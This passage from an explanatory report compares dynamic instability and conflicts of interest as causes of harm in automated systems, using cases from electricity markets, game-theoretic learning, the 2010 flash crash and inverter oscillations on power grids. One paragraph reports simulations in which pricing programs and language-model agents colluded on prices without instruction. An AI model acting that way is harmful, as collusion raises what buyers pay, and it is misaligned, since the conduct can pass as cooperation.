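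3. On the day itself, J.P. Morgan asked slightly more than the going price. The operator often responded by cutting the plant back to its minimum output, and J.P. Morgan in effect paid another generator to supply the rest.
4. The rules guaranteed a selected plant at least its asking price for the minimum output. Because of a quirk in the payment formula, a plant that had been cut back received the full $90 on top of its market revenue for the same power.

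On September 22, 2010, one plant earned $71,962 at market prices and cost $106,567 to run, a loss of $34,605. J.P. Morgan then received $159,987 under the guarantee, for a profit of $125,382. Over about six months, two plants that had rarely run before made $27 million this way, before rent. J.P. Morgan agreed to pay a $285 million penalty and give up $125 million in profits. It admitted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules.

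Both tests point to a conflict of interest. If J.P. Morgan had wanted cheap electricity for California, it would have had no reason to bid this way. Faster software or fresher data would not have helped, because the software was applying the payment rules correctly. In response to J.P. Morgan's bids, the grid operators in California and the Midwest asked FERC five times to change the rules. Monitoring also mattered. According to CAISO's *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers* (2013), the California operator's own monitors detected the strategies, and $124 million went back to ratepayers.

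The J.P. Morgan case is not a social dilemma, because the bank gained what electricity buyers lost and would not have been better off if everyone had held back. The same is true of the generators that raised prices in 2000. The electricity record is therefore strong evidence that people exploit automated systems when their interests conflict with other people's, but weaker evidence that every party will overuse a shared resource until all of them lose. Willis and colleagues mention a case closer to that pattern, in which AI companies' crawlers competed to download training data from small code-hosting websites and accidentally knocked some of them offline.

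Pricing algorithms can harm buyers in a similar way. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite simulations in which pricing programs, and more recently language-model agents, reached collusive outcomes without being told to collude. The simulations do not show how often this happens in real markets. Sellers who collude to keep prices high are cooperating with one another, and a seller who undercuts them is defecting. An engineer who tests only whether agents cooperate could therefore mistake price fixing for a success.

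### What the games leave out

In the games, unlike in most infrastructure, actions take effect immediately and agents see current conditions. In both 2017 gridworlds, the current state and the agents' current moves determine the next state. An apple disappears as soon as an agent takes it, and agents see their surroundings without delay. According to *Theory of Scene* (2026), which reran GovSim without the discussions, that simulation also removes each round's catch immediately and shows every agent the current stock.

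The shared resources also have little inertia, so the agents' effects on them mostly stop growing when the agents stop acting. A radiator stays hot after the thermostat turns it off and can heat a room past its target, but a lake does not keep losing fish after the boats return. The energy reserve in *Draining the Energy Commons* is a partial exception, because draining it too far gradually reduces how much it can hold.

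These assumptions rule out oscillations caused by old readings, like those of the delayed heating unit. They also rule out the kind of clash Ford described between two loops with drifting clocks, since every agent acts once in each round. An experiment with these rules could not have found either problem, however common it is in practice.

Other instabilities remain possible. Suppose the five fishing firms all want to keep the lake at 60 tons. Each month, each firm catches a tenth of the stock, which would hold the lake steady, plus 22% of any excess above 60 tons or minus 22% of any shortfall. At 70 tons, each firm catches 9.2 tons, and the remaining 24 tons double to 48. Each firm then catches only 2.16 tons, and the stock rises to 74.4. The swings grow even though the firms share an objective, know the current stock and act on it immediately. If each firm used 10% instead of 22%, the lake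 would return to 60 tons in one month.

Resource stocks can also boom and crash. In Perolat and colleagues' orchard, apples grow back more slowly as nearby apples disappear, so depletion speeds up further depletion. Learning creates another feedback loop, because each agent's new behaviour changes what the others experience. This loop can include old information. In experiments by Leibo and colleagues, agents learned from a store of 100,000 past steps, or about 100 games. A store ten times larger made them less aggressive in Gathering, although their rewards stayed the same. So how much agents defect can depend on how they learn as well as on what they are rewarded for.

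Researchers who build these games say they keep them simple on purpose. Willis and colleagues chose simple games to separate strategic reasoning from the complexity of the environment. In their example, AI assistants share an online service with limited capacity. Each assistant knows how to use the service, and the difficult part is deciding how much of it to use. Piatti and colleagues argue that simpler scenarios let them study cooperation more systematically, and Perolat and colleagues call their model "reductionist".

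This is a good defence of what the experiments were designed to show. If agents overuse a resource when there is no delay, delay cannot be the cause, and incentives become a more convincing explanation. But a game without delay cannot show that incentives do more harm than delay. Comparing the two would take an experiment that varied both, or a real system in which both were present for years. The internet is one such system, since any sender could have gained by ignoring signs of congestion.

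## The view that the two harms cannot be separated

On the third view, instability and conflicting interests are two properties of one system, rather than rival explanations as in the first two views. What the parties want affects how strongly they react to one another, and their reactions affect whether the system settles.

### Sorting failures by incentives

Hammond and colleagues allow for both properties in the same case. They sort the failures of multi-agent systems by what the agents want and whether they ought to cooperate. The failures they list are miscoordination, conflict, and collusion, in which agents cooperate when they ought to compete. They count destabilising dynamics among seven risk factors that can lead to these failures.

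This taxonomy is useful because it lets people classify an event by both motive and mechanism. Hammond and colleagues, for instance, classify military escalation as both conflict and destabilising dynamics. Their category of collusion also covers price fixing.

The taxonomy is less clear about controllers that share an objective and still oscillate. Formally, this is miscoordination, since Hammond and colleagues apply that term whenever agents with identical preferences fall short of the best joint result. But their examples are incompatible conventions, agents that cannot tell whose action caused an outcome, and agents with too little experience of one another. They expect such problems to ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. Communication would help two heating units that could agree to take turns, but not a single unit with *k* = 1.5 and an old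 reading, which oscillates even when there is no other unit to coordinate with.

The category of conflict is too broad in a different way. It includes any case where agents' goals partly differ and another outcome would be better for at least one of them and worse for none. In Ford's cloud example, the application company and the provider have different goals, and both would gain if the traffic stopped swinging. The swing therefore counts as conflict, even though neither firm caused it by pursuing its interests at the other's expense. Classifying an outcome as conflict describes how the agents' goals are related, but doesn't show that the difference in goals caused the damage.

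### Players who never settle

The theory of learning in games gives a stronger argument for the third view. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One player wins a point from the other if their choices match and loses a point if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to play heads half the time.

Suppose both players learn by multiplicative weights, a rule that moves each player towards whichever action does better against the other's present mix. Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning*, give the rule in a form that, for two actions, comes to

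new odds of heads = old odds × e^(*η* × (payoff of heads − payoff of tails)).

The learning rate *η* plays the part of a gain. Let *η* be 1, and let the matcher start at 60% heads and the opponent at 50%. The matcher's two actions pay the same, so it stays at 60%. For the opponent, heads loses 0.2 points on average and tails wins 0.2. The difference is −0.4, so the opponent's odds of heads fall from 1 to 0.67, which is a 40% chance. Tails now pays better for the matcher, which moves towards it in the next round. The chance of heads then develops like this:

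| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Matcher** | 60% | 60% | 50% | 32% | 18% | 17% | 37% | 76% | 95% | 99% |
| **Opponent** | 50% | 40% | 31% | 31% | 48% | 77% | 93% | 96% | 88% | 55% |

The matcher keeps chasing and the opponent keeps running away. After nine rounds the opponent is nearly back where it started, but the matcher has gone from 60% heads to 99%.

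Near the equilibrium, each round multiplies the players' distance from it by √(1 + *η*²). A lower learning rate slows this outward spiral but cannot stop it. If the players learn continuously instead of in steps, the spiral closes into a loop. Mertikopoulos and colleagues studied such continuous learning in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. They proved that, for a large family of learning rules, almost every path of play repeatedly returns arbitrarily close to its starting point if the equilibrium mixes all the available actions. This holds even when the two players use different rules from the family.

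In *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (Bailey, Nagarajan and Piliouras, 2021), players draw their actions at random and learn from the results, but their strategies still move away from equilibrium. In the limit, each player uses a single action at a time. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) reviews earlier proofs of the same drift, after which play fluctuates erratically near the extremes.

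In matching pennies, the circling does no collective harm. The players' points always add up to zero, and in the continuous version each player's average play still approaches the equilibrium. Swings matter when they do harm directly, for example by overloading a line, and they can also defeat a mechanism that relies on the players reaching equilibrium. Hammond and colleagues mention auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, which makes honest bidding the best strategy. Bidding programs that adapt to one another may never settle on honest bids, and the auction then loses the property its designers wanted.

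The circling stops under both of the report's tests. If both players earn a point when the coins match, they soon settle on heads, so the conflict was necessary for the circling. But changing how the players learn also stops it. Suppose each player first calculates where the other's next step will lead and responds to that. With *η* = 0.5, each round near the equilibrium then multiplies the distance from it by about 0.9 instead of 1.12, and play settles even though the players' interests are just as opposed. *Forward Looking Best-Response Multiplicative Weights Update Methods for Bilinear Zero-sum Games* (2021) proves that a related rule converges when the equilibrium is unique. Changing the learning rule is retuning in a broad sense, since it changes how the players react and not what they want.

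### Games that do settle

A potential game has a single number, the potential, that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever any one player changes its action. If players take turns and each chooses a best response, every change of action raises the potential. If the number of possible outcomes is finite, the potential cannot rise forever, so play must stop at an equilibrium.

Matching pennies has no potential. Starting from two heads, the opponent gains 2 points by switching to tails, and the matcher gains 2 by following. The opponent then gains 2 by switching back to heads, and the matcher gains 2 by following again. A potential would have to rise by 8 over these four switches and also return to its starting value, which is impossible.

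The reservoir from the first section is a potential game, as are simple models of routers that each pick the fastest path. Drawing always adds 1 to a pump's own payoff, so the potential is the number of pumps that draw. When both pumps start drawing, the potential rises from 0 to 2 while their combined payoff falls from 0 to −2. A potential guarantees that players who take turns improving their own payoffs will reach an equilibrium, but it doesn't guarantee that the equilibrium will be a good one.

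Controllers with a shared objective also play a potential game, because their common payoff can serve as the potential. This is why the two heating units with *k* = 1.2 settle when they take turns, but it does not guarantee that controllers settle when they act simultaneously. *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent* (2019) cites a 2017 proof that even two players with two actions each can behave chaotically under multiplicative weights in a potential game. Play can therefore continue forever without opposed interests, though opposed interests remove one reason for it to stop.

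### Prices that close a loop

Charging for a resource can turn an incentive problem into a feedback problem. In the reservoir, a constant charge of 1.5 per unit stops both pumps from drawing. But suppose a manager sets each day's charge based on the previous day's use, at 1.5 per unit if both pumps drew and nothing otherwise. Both pumps draw on the first day, neither draws on the second, and both draw again on the third, so the charge halves the overuse but creates a limit cycle.

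Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter studied this problem in electricity markets in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing* (2011). In the simplest version of their model, the grid operator assumes that customers will use as much power in the next interval as they did in the last, and sets the price to the cost of supplying one more unit at that level. Customers see the price and adjust their use, which determines the operator's next forecast.

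Whether this loop settles depends on the elasticities of demand and supply, which measure the percentage change in each when the price changes by 1%. Suppose the elasticity is 0.6 for demand, ignoring its minus sign, and 0.5 for supply. If the price is 1% too high, customers use 0.6% less. Because a 1% price change moves supply by only 0.5%, the operator must cut the price to 1.2% below its proper level to match the lower demand. The next price is then 1.44% too high. Each interval reverses the error and multiplies it by the ratio of the elasticities, 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. With a new price every five minutes, a small error grows about tenfold in 65 minutes. If the demand elasticity were 0.25, the ratio would be 0.5 and the error would fade.

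Roozbehani and colleagues proved that the market is stable if the ratio stays below one at every price. This condition is not always necessary, and in one of their examples the market is stable even though the ratio reaches 2. In a simulated market where most of the demand responded to the price, real-time pricing made prices about 51 times as volatile. In another simulated market, where much more of the demand ignored the price, demand became 2.3 times as volatile.

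No customer in the model tries to manipulate the market, and at the right price their selfish choices would produce the best result for everyone. A customer who cared only about total welfare and took the posted price as the true cost of another unit would buy just as much as a selfish one. By the shared-objective test, then, defection doesn't explain the instability.

The retuning test is harder to apply here. A customer's elasticity depends on how much another unit of power is worth to that customer, so the loop's gain depends partly on what people want. Nobody can change the gain without changing someone's objective, but the operator can change its forecast, for example by combining demand from several past intervals. In simulations by Roozbehani and colleagues, such forecasts could not stabilise a market from every starting point once the ratio exceeded about 1.05, though they could keep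 it stable near its equilibrium up to a ratio of about 3. This case is the best evidence for the third view, because preferences and gain are the same quantity in it.

An oscillation can also be profitable for the owners of the controllers that cause it. The Belgian grid operator publishes a price every minute and encourages companies to depart from their schedules when doing so helps balance the grid. TenneT, the Dutch operator, has a similar arrangement, which it calls passive balancing. *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models* (Bruninx, Decuyper and colleagues, 2026) simulates batteries that respond to the Belgian price, which reaches them about two minutes late. Each battery discharges at full power when the price is above one threshold and charges at full power when it is below another. Adding 200 megawatts of batteries cut the operator's balancing costs by about 12.5%. With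 more, the batteries overshot and the operator had to buy power to correct them. At 450 megawatts and above, its costs were higher than with no batteries, but the owners still made a profit.

The owners therefore had a reason to carry on. The accounts would not have exposed the problem, because companies pay for their imbalance over each 15-minute period, and the swings from minute to minute largely cancelled out over that time. The companies might not solve this by adapting. *Insights from Game Theory into the Impact of Smart Balancing* (2025) models two companies that learn whether to respond to such a price. In a significant fraction of games, they settled on a stable pair of strategies that overcorrected the original disturbance.

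Hirth (2026), in *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, found a much smaller problem with electric cars. Hirth simulated 100 German households, half of which had a car that charged when power was cheapest. With prices fixed in advance, the cars charged together and raised the local grid's peak by 260%, after an adjustment for the extra electricity they used. When prices rose in response to the charging, the increase was 5%. The cars' owners wanted the same thing in both cases. But Hirth calculated the equilibrium directly, assuming that electricity retailers correctly anticipate how the cars will respond. Hirth notes anecdotal evidence that today's retailers do not. Roozbehani and colleagues studied whether a market reaches its equilibrium, so the two results are compatible.

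Some engineers now design incentives and feedback together. *Online Electricity Pricing from Frequency Measurements* (2026) derives a price directly from the grid's frequency using the formula of a standard industrial controller, so whoever sets the gains in that formula also decides what generators earn.

### The 2010 flash crash

On May 6, 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes. Staff of the two federal market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, published their findings that September (*Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*). CFTC commissioner Chilton wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that bad economic news from Europe had already made markets nervous, and sellers were struggling to find buyers. A large investor then used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth over $4 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless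 of price or time (WatersTechnology, *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*).

This rule contains a feedback loop. Each contract the program sold added to the trading volume, and so added 0.09 contracts to the program's sales in the next minute. That effect alone would die out, but if other traders resold each contract so quickly that it changed hands 12 times within the minute, it would add 1.08 contracts, and sales would keep growing. Hammond and colleagues report that trading volume during the crash was almost eight times that of the same period a day earlier, though this doesn't show how much of it the program's own sales caused.

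Other traders made the fall worse by leaving the market. According to Finextra's *Flash in the pan?*, the official report devotes a section to their withdrawal and the resulting shortage of buyers. Some securities traded at absurd prices. Arbitrageurs, who profit from price differences between markets, spread the disruption to other exchanges within minutes. Late price quotes may have added to the confusion. ForexLive (2010) reports that for more than five minutes, the New York Stock Exchange's quotes in 1,665 securities arrived at least 5 to 20 seconds late.

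The traders' interests were opposed, since a buyer in a falling market loses what the seller avoids losing. Anyone who stopped buying was protecting their own money at the expense of those who still had to sell. But the large investor did not want to crash the market it was selling in. Later work has concentrated on high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. Hammond and colleagues cite studies that concluded these programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances, but did not cause it.

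Both tests again yield a possible cure. Traders who all wanted orderly prices would have had a reason to keep buying. A temporary halt in trading, which changes only the timing, can also interrupt such a fall. Hammond and colleagues suggest similar enforced pauses for AI agents. In their table of case studies, they list the crash under network effects and destabilising dynamics and assign it no failure mode. This classification leaves out the traders' reasons for withdrawing, which were part of the loop.

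### Whether separate labels are still useful

If interests and settling are separate properties, there are four combinations:

| | Behaviour settles | Behaviour does not settle |
|---|---|---|
| **Interests aligned** | Two heating units with *k* = 0.6 reach their target | Two heating units with *k* = 1.2 swing more and more widely |
| **Interests opposed** | Both reservoir pumps draw every day | The players of matching pennies spiral outwards |

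The first two views each focus on one cell, instability at the top right and defection at the bottom left. Supporters of the third view point to the bottom right, where the flash crash and the Belgian batteries belong. Even the top left is not always safe, since the two drivers who pulled to different sides for an emergency vehicle had the same goal and followed settled habits.

A defender of separate labels can accept this table and still argue that the labels are needed to choose a remedy. Lowering the gain fixes the problem in the heating units but not in the pumps. A constant charge fixes the problem in the pumps, but the heating units have no conflict for it to resolve. An engineer who knew only that interests and dynamics are connected would not know which remedy to try.

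This reply is convincing for the top right and the bottom left. At the bottom right, either kind of remedy may work, and one measure can act on both properties. In the Belgian simulation, one proposed price formula gave less extreme prices and the lowest balancing costs at 300 megawatts and above. It changed both what the owners earned and how often their batteries reacted. Such a change can also go wrong. The manager's variable charge reduced the overuse only by making the pumps oscillate. Anyone who changes an incentive in a system with delays therefore needs to test whether the system still settles.

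## Whether serious harm occurs without any conflict of interest: power grids

Power grids are a good test of the first view. Different companies own the controllers, so conflicting interests are always a possible explanation, and fault recorders take thousands of measurements a second. Since 2007, wind and solar plants in several countries have oscillated against the grid or against one another, usually with no broken equipment. The oscillations tend to start in the plants' inverters, the software-controlled, fast-acting power electronics that connect solar, wind and battery plants to the grid.

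### How an inverter follows the grid

The voltage on a grid rises and falls 50 or 60 times a second (50 or 60 hertz). Magnetic forces keep a conventional generator's heavy rotor in step with this wave, but most inverters have to measure it. Wachter, Gröll and Hagenmeyer (2023) explain in *Survey of real-world grid incidents* that a grid-following inverter feeds in a controlled current and tracks the voltage with a phase-locked loop. This loop is itself a feedback controller, which compares its estimate of the wave with the measured voltage and speeds the estimate up or slows it down until the two match. The inverter then uses the estimate to time its current.

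According to *Mechanism Analysis of Dynamic Phenomena in Power Grids* (Fan, 2023), engineers designed these controls for a strong grid, where the inverter barely affects the voltage. In a weak grid, the inverter's own current changes the voltage it follows. The usual measure of grid strength is the short-circuit ratio, the power the grid could deliver into a short circuit at the connection point divided by the plant's capacity. In Fan's example the ratio is 1.15, and 10% more current lowers the voltage by 20%. Power is voltage times current, so the plant delivers 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 of its previous power. A controller that responds to this shortfall by increasing the current further makes it worse. If the ratio were 10, the same extra current would lower the voltage by only about 0.1%, and the power would rise by almost 10%.

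The inverter's current also shifts the timing of the voltage wave, so the phase-locked loop partly tracks its own inverter's effect. A fast loop reacts more strongly to these shifts and can keep an oscillation going.

Shah, Lu and Modi (2024), in *Identifying Potential Sub-Synchronous Oscillations Using Impedance Scan Approach*, express the gain around this feedback loop as the grid's impedance divided by the inverter's. Impedance measures how much the voltage changes when the current does. If the inverter and the grid are each stable alone and this ratio is below one at every frequency, they are also stable together, by the small-gain theorem. A strong laboratory supply has almost no impedance, so an inverter can easily pass a test on one and still oscillate in a remote district, where the grid's impedance is higher.

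Delay can also cause oscillations. In 2011, a Texas wind plant began to oscillate at 4 hertz when a line was out of service. Slowing its voltage control helped, although according to published research, fast voltage control improves stability. Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2022) offer an explanation in *Real-World Subsynchronous Oscillation Events in Power Grids*, a survey by a task force of the engineers' association IEEE. The earlier research covered control inside each inverter, where delay is negligible. The Texas plant had a central controller that sent commands to its turbines, and the researchers assume these commands took about a tenth of a second. In a simple model with that delay, raising the gain to about 2.6 times its starting value produces an oscillation at 2 hertz.

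### How resistance becomes negative

Long power lines have inductance, which opposes changes in current and limits how much power they can carry. Utilities often put capacitors in series with a line to cancel part of its inductance. But capacitors and inductance also pass energy back and forth at a natural frequency, like a weight bouncing on a spring. If the capacitors cancel half the inductance of a 60-hertz line, the natural frequency is 60 × √0.5, or about 42 hertz. The inductance of transformers and generators lowers it further. Oscillations below the grid's own frequency are called subsynchronous.

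Switching a line on or off starts a small current at the natural frequency. Normally, resistance turns the current's energy into heat and the current dies away. A device that adds energy at that frequency acts as a negative resistance.

A common type of wind turbine, the doubly fed induction generator, can do this. Its fixed winding connects directly to the grid, while an inverter controls the current in its rotor. The slow current on the line creates a magnetic field that turns more slowly than the rotor, so the rotor adds energy to that current. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, the rotor turns at 0.75 times the grid's frequency, and the line's natural frequency is 0.70 times the grid's. The slip, which measures how far the rotor lags behind the field, is 1 − 0.75/0.70 = −0.07. Measured from the line, the rotor's effective resistance is its actual resistance *r* divided by the slip,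 or about −14*r*.

Suppose *r* is 1 ohm and the rest of the circuit has a resistance of 20 ohms. The net resistance is 20 − 14 = 6 ohms, so the oscillation fades. The turbine's software can reverse this, because its control of the rotor current acts like extra resistance in the rotor. If it raises *r* to 2 ohms, the turbine contributes −28 ohms and the net resistance is −8 ohms. The oscillation's size changes over time *t* by the factor

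e^(−*Rt*/2*L*),

where *R* is the net resistance and *L* the inductance. With an inductance of 0.4 henries, the first oscillation shrinks to a tenth of its size in about 0.3 seconds, while the second grows tenfold in less than a quarter of a second. In a real case in Minnesota in 2007, the current rose from under 100 amperes to about 1,000 in 0.3 seconds.

The danger also depends on wind speed. In a stronger wind, the rotor might turn at 0.95 of the grid's frequency and contribute only −2.8*r*, so the software setting that fails in the calculation above would be safe.

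### Nineteen events

Cheng and colleagues collected 19 entries from 2007 to 2021 on subsynchronous oscillations at wind and solar plants where properties of the grid, such as series capacitors or low grid strength, were known to play a part. The list documents that such oscillations happen and what caused them, but because it covers only known cases of one kind of fault, it cannot be used to estimate how common they are compared with other faults or with market manipulation.

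Four entries involve series capacitors and doubly fed turbines, and the other 15 involve weak grids. Wind plants in weak grids mostly oscillated at less than 10 hertz, while solar plants oscillated at 7 to 22 hertz. Some entries cover many events, and one part of northern China had 58 in a year. In at least eight of the 19 entries, owners or manufacturers changed the plants' controls afterwards. Other remedies involved changes to the grid. A Canadian utility stopped a 20-hertz oscillation by closing a switch that strengthened the connection, and in Scotland an oscillation eased after some conventional plants came back into service.

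### Texas, 2009 and 2017

On October 22, 2009, a fallen wire caused a fault on a 345-kilovolt line in south Texas, and circuit breakers correctly disconnected the line. This left two wind farms connected to the grid only by an 80-mile line with series capacitors, according to *Sub-Synchronous Interaction between Series-Compensated Transmission Lines and Generation* (2011) by NERC, which oversees the reliability of North America's grids. The farms had about 300 doubly fed turbines and a capacity of 485 megawatts.

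Current at 20 to 30 hertz appeared almost at once. Gross (2010), in *Sub-Synchronous Grid Conditions*, estimates that the turbines were damaged about 200 milliseconds after the line was disconnected, when the voltage passed 1.5 times its normal level. The voltage rose to almost twice its normal level and also damaged the utility's equipment, including the capacitors. After one and a half seconds, a bypass removed the capacitors from the circuit and the oscillation stopped.

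No relay on the market could detect the problem. Engineers reprogrammed an existing one within a few months, but when they replayed the 2009 recording through it, it took 170 milliseconds to react. That was barely before the damage, so relays alone left little margin for safety. The wind farms later installed controls that damp the oscillation, and the utility reduced the capacitors from 50% of the line's inductance to 30%. The formula for slip shows why the reduction helps. Because the wind farms were partway along the line, the effective level for them had been 80%. With the rotor at the grid's frequency and other inductance ignored, that level gives a resistance of −8.5*r*. Cutting it in the same proportion, to 48%, gives −2.3*r*.

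Chatterjee, Nekkalapu and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of Sub/Super-Synchronous Control Interaction Paths Using Dissipative Energy Flow*, simulated the Texas layout. The system was stable until they doubled several gains in the turbines' controls from 2 to 4, which made it oscillate. The simulation shows that raising the gains alone can start the oscillation. It doesn't show exactly how close the real wind farms were to being stable, because the researchers deliberately chose a capacitor size near the limit of stability and the simulated current oscillated at 12 hertz instead of 20 to 30.

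Three more oscillations followed in south Texas in 2017, at 22.5 to 26.5 hertz, each after the loss of a line left wind farms connected directly to series capacitors. Huang and Gong (2018), in *South Texas SSR*, report that plants disconnected in two cases and stayed online in the third, with no damage. Manufacturers then updated the controllers. The oscillations occurred even though the owners had already studied this risk and fitted damping controls. Cheng and colleagues partly blame inaccurate computer models of the plants. It took a year to reproduce the fault in simulation and design a better control.

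### Hami, 2015

Wind farms near Hami, in the Chinese region of Xinjiang, send all their power through inverters and over lines more than 100 kilometres long to the main grid. The system has no series capacitors. On July 1, 2015, the farms began to oscillate at about 30 hertz. The oscillation spread across the grid and happened to match a frequency at which the generator shafts at a coal-fired power station twist. Relays shut the generators down to protect the shafts, and the power on a long-distance line to central China fell from 4,500 megawatts to 3,000.

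It is less clear what started the oscillation at Hami than in Texas. It could appear even when a wind plant exported only 5 megawatts, so high output was not the trigger. Cheng and colleagues describe poor design of the phase-locked loop as a speculated cause, though later simulations confirmed that badly chosen settings can produce such an oscillation. Cheng and colleagues report no retuning at Hami. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Subsynchronous Interaction Between Direct-Drive PMSG Based Wind Farms and Weak AC Networks* that nobody had reported or analysed this type of interaction before.

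### West Murray, 2018 to 2021

The West Murray zone covers parts of New South Wales and Victoria, far from Australia's large conventional generators. By 2018 it had many new solar and wind plants, all with grid-following inverters. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) noticed small voltage oscillations there at about 7 or 8 hertz. According to AEMO's *West Murray Zone Power System Oscillations 2020-2021* (2023), simulations showed that the loss of one line could set off a sustained oscillation, and tests on the real network confirmed it.

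In simulation, reducing the number of inverters online calmed the oscillation enough, but reducing the output of the solar farms responsible did not. AEMO therefore limited the number of inverters at five solar farms from September 2019. PV Tech's *Constraints on Australian solar farms lifted following 'mammoth' industry effort* reports that the farms had a combined capacity of 350 megawatts and ran at half of it for seven months. The number of heating units acting at once also mattered.

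pv magazine (2020) put the farms' lost revenue at $1 million a day. That looks too high. Half of 350 megawatts for eight hours of full sun is 1,400 megawatt-hours, so each would have had to be worth about $700, far above the usual price of wholesale power. But the farms were not the only losers, because the problem also held up new connections in an area where some 45 other projects were at various stages.

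The inverter manufacturer, SMA, worked with AEMO on new settings that changed the phase-locked loop and added a fast correction to the inverters' current. AEMO's *Constraints lifted for West Murray solar farms* (2020) announced that tests had succeeded and that the operator was provisionally ending the limits.

Four months later, a different oscillation appeared, even though retuning had cured the first. On August 20, 2020, a line tripped because of an incorrect protection setting, and the voltage swung at 19 hertz for about 30 seconds. Similar episodes followed, some without any visible disturbance and some lasting up to 45 minutes, with voltage swings of up to 2.2%. AEMO did not consider them an immediate threat. Shah and colleagues later found that a few plants had a poorly damped resonance of their own at about 17 hertz, which became unstable in certain conditions. Neighbouring plants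 could make it worse by raising the impedance that another plant faced.

### Kaua'i and Vietnam

The Hawaiian island of Kaua'i has its own small grid. Before dawn on November 21, 2021, an oil-fired plant shut down while supplying 60.6% of the island's power. Batteries at four solar plants began to make up the loss within 50 milliseconds and stopped the fall in frequency within 1.5 seconds. Their output also oscillated at 18 to 20 hertz for about a minute, with two plants moving opposite to the other two. Only 3.7% of the island's load was disconnected.

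*Analysis of November 21, 2021, Kaua'i Island Power System 18–20 Hz Oscillations* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) traced the oscillation to two of the plants. Their phase-locked loops had a gain of 0.15, which they needed to meet the utility's rule that batteries react within 50 milliseconds. In simulation, the oscillation was removed by either lowering the gain to 0.10 or making the two plants respond about a quarter less strongly to changes in frequency. The utility has since switched one of the plants to grid-forming control, in which an inverter sets its own voltage wave instead of following the grid's, and this has worked in practice. The conflict was between two aims of the same utility, a fast response and a stable one.

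Vietnam's first confirmed case at a solar plant came during planned grid work that left a 600-megawatt plant connected to the 500-kilovolt network only through lines with series capacitors. While the plant's output was low, operators energised another line from the plant's end. A current at about 33 hertz grew large and lasted 10 seconds, until a surge arrester failed and protective devices disconnected the line and a transformer. The national operator now avoids switching lines near such plants when the grid is weak, energises lines from the grid's end, and shuts the plant down temporarily if switching is unavoidable. It has not relied on retuning, which is difficult at existing plants. The problem has not recurred.

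### What the tests show

| Event | Would the harm have remained if everyone had shared an objective? | Would retuning have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| Texas, 2009 | Yes | Probably; simulation and later damping controls support this |
| Hami, 2015 | Yes | Plausibly, but the cause is uncertain |
| West Murray, 7–8 hertz | Yes | Yes, as tests on the real network showed |
| Kaua'i, 2021 | Yes; the batteries were already working towards the same end | Yes, in simulation |
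| Vietnam | Yes | Unknown; the operator changed its switching instead |

The answers in the middle column take the equipment and its settings as given. The owners in Texas did not benefit from a voltage that damaged their own turbines, and none of the five Australian solar farms gained an advantage over the others by oscillating. The circuit would have behaved the same way if one company had owned every plant and line. These are clear cases of dynamic instability, and they show that interaction can cause harm without a conflict of interest.

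The right-hand column is less uniform. Only the West Murray case is a full demonstration, with a fault, a change of settings and a test on the real network. In Vietnam, the remedy was to stop creating the dangerous circuit, which is more like improving the insulation between two heated rooms than lowering the gain.

### Whether owners skimp on studies

A defender of the second view could accept all this and ask why the settings were wrong. Careful studies cost money, and a plant's owner bears only part of the cost of an oscillation. Suppose four plants share a weak line. Each owner can pay $1 million for a study and retuning, which prevents an expected loss of $3 million split equally among all four owners. Each owner therefore saves only $0.75 million by its own study and does better to skip it, but if all four pay, each saves $3 million for $1 million. This meets both of Dawes's conditions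 for a social dilemma, even though the harm would be an oscillation.

Some of the evidence is consistent with a conflict of interest. At Hami, oscillation from the wind farms shut down generators that belonged to someone else. Gross quotes typical wording from connection agreements that makes a generator's owner responsible for studies and for protecting its own equipment. This gives the owner less reason to worry about its neighbours' equipment. SMA's head of service in Australia told pv magazine that the West Murray plants had won approval without detailed modelling of the wider area, and that today's process would have caught the problem. SMA had supplied the inverters, so it had a reason to blame the approvals.

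Ignorance explains the early cases better. Before the Minnesota event, planners checked whether the new capacitors would endanger nearby combustion turbines, but they didn't check the wind turbines because they assumed that type was immune. Liu and colleagues considered the Xinjiang oscillation a new phenomenon. Owners could not have skimped on protection against a danger that nobody had described. The Texas plants of 2017 are a fairer test of the objection, since the risk was known by then. Their owners had paid for studies and damping controls and still had the problem. Owners also bear much of the cost, as the burnt-out turbines and idle solar farms show.

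Secrecy is a stronger example of self-interest. Manufacturers keep their control software confidential and supply it, if at all, as a model that engineers can run but not read. Dong and colleagues had such models for only two of the four plants on Kaua'i and had to approximate the other two. As in Ford's cloud example, the secrecy makes the oscillation harder to foresee but doesn't cause it.

### Joint studies before connection

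The main safeguard is to simulate a new plant together with its neighbours before it connects. ESIG's *Special Studies*, a set of slides for grid engineers, lists the occasions for such a study, which include new series capacitors near existing inverters and new inverters near conventional generators. The number of cases grows quickly. Five lines that may each be in or out of service give 2⁵ = 32 possible networks. Slides that ESIG published on the Texas operator's method describe three steps to keep the work manageable:

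1. Engineers list the combinations of outages that would leave a plant connected directly to series capacitors.
2. For each combination, they scan a range of frequencies for negative net resistance.
3. They run a detailed simulation only where the scan shows a risk.

Even so, the work is slow. In the West Murray study, Shah and colleagues needed two to four hours to scan one plant alone under one set of conditions, and two to four days to scan it within a model of the whole area. The results are only as accurate as the manufacturers' models, as events in Texas showed in 2017. They also go out of date, because each plant added later changes grid conditions for its neighbours.

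A rule requiring these studies addresses both possible causes, because it supplies knowledge that no single owner has and stops owners from leaving the expense to others. Its success would therefore not show which cause had been the problem.

### How serious the harm has been

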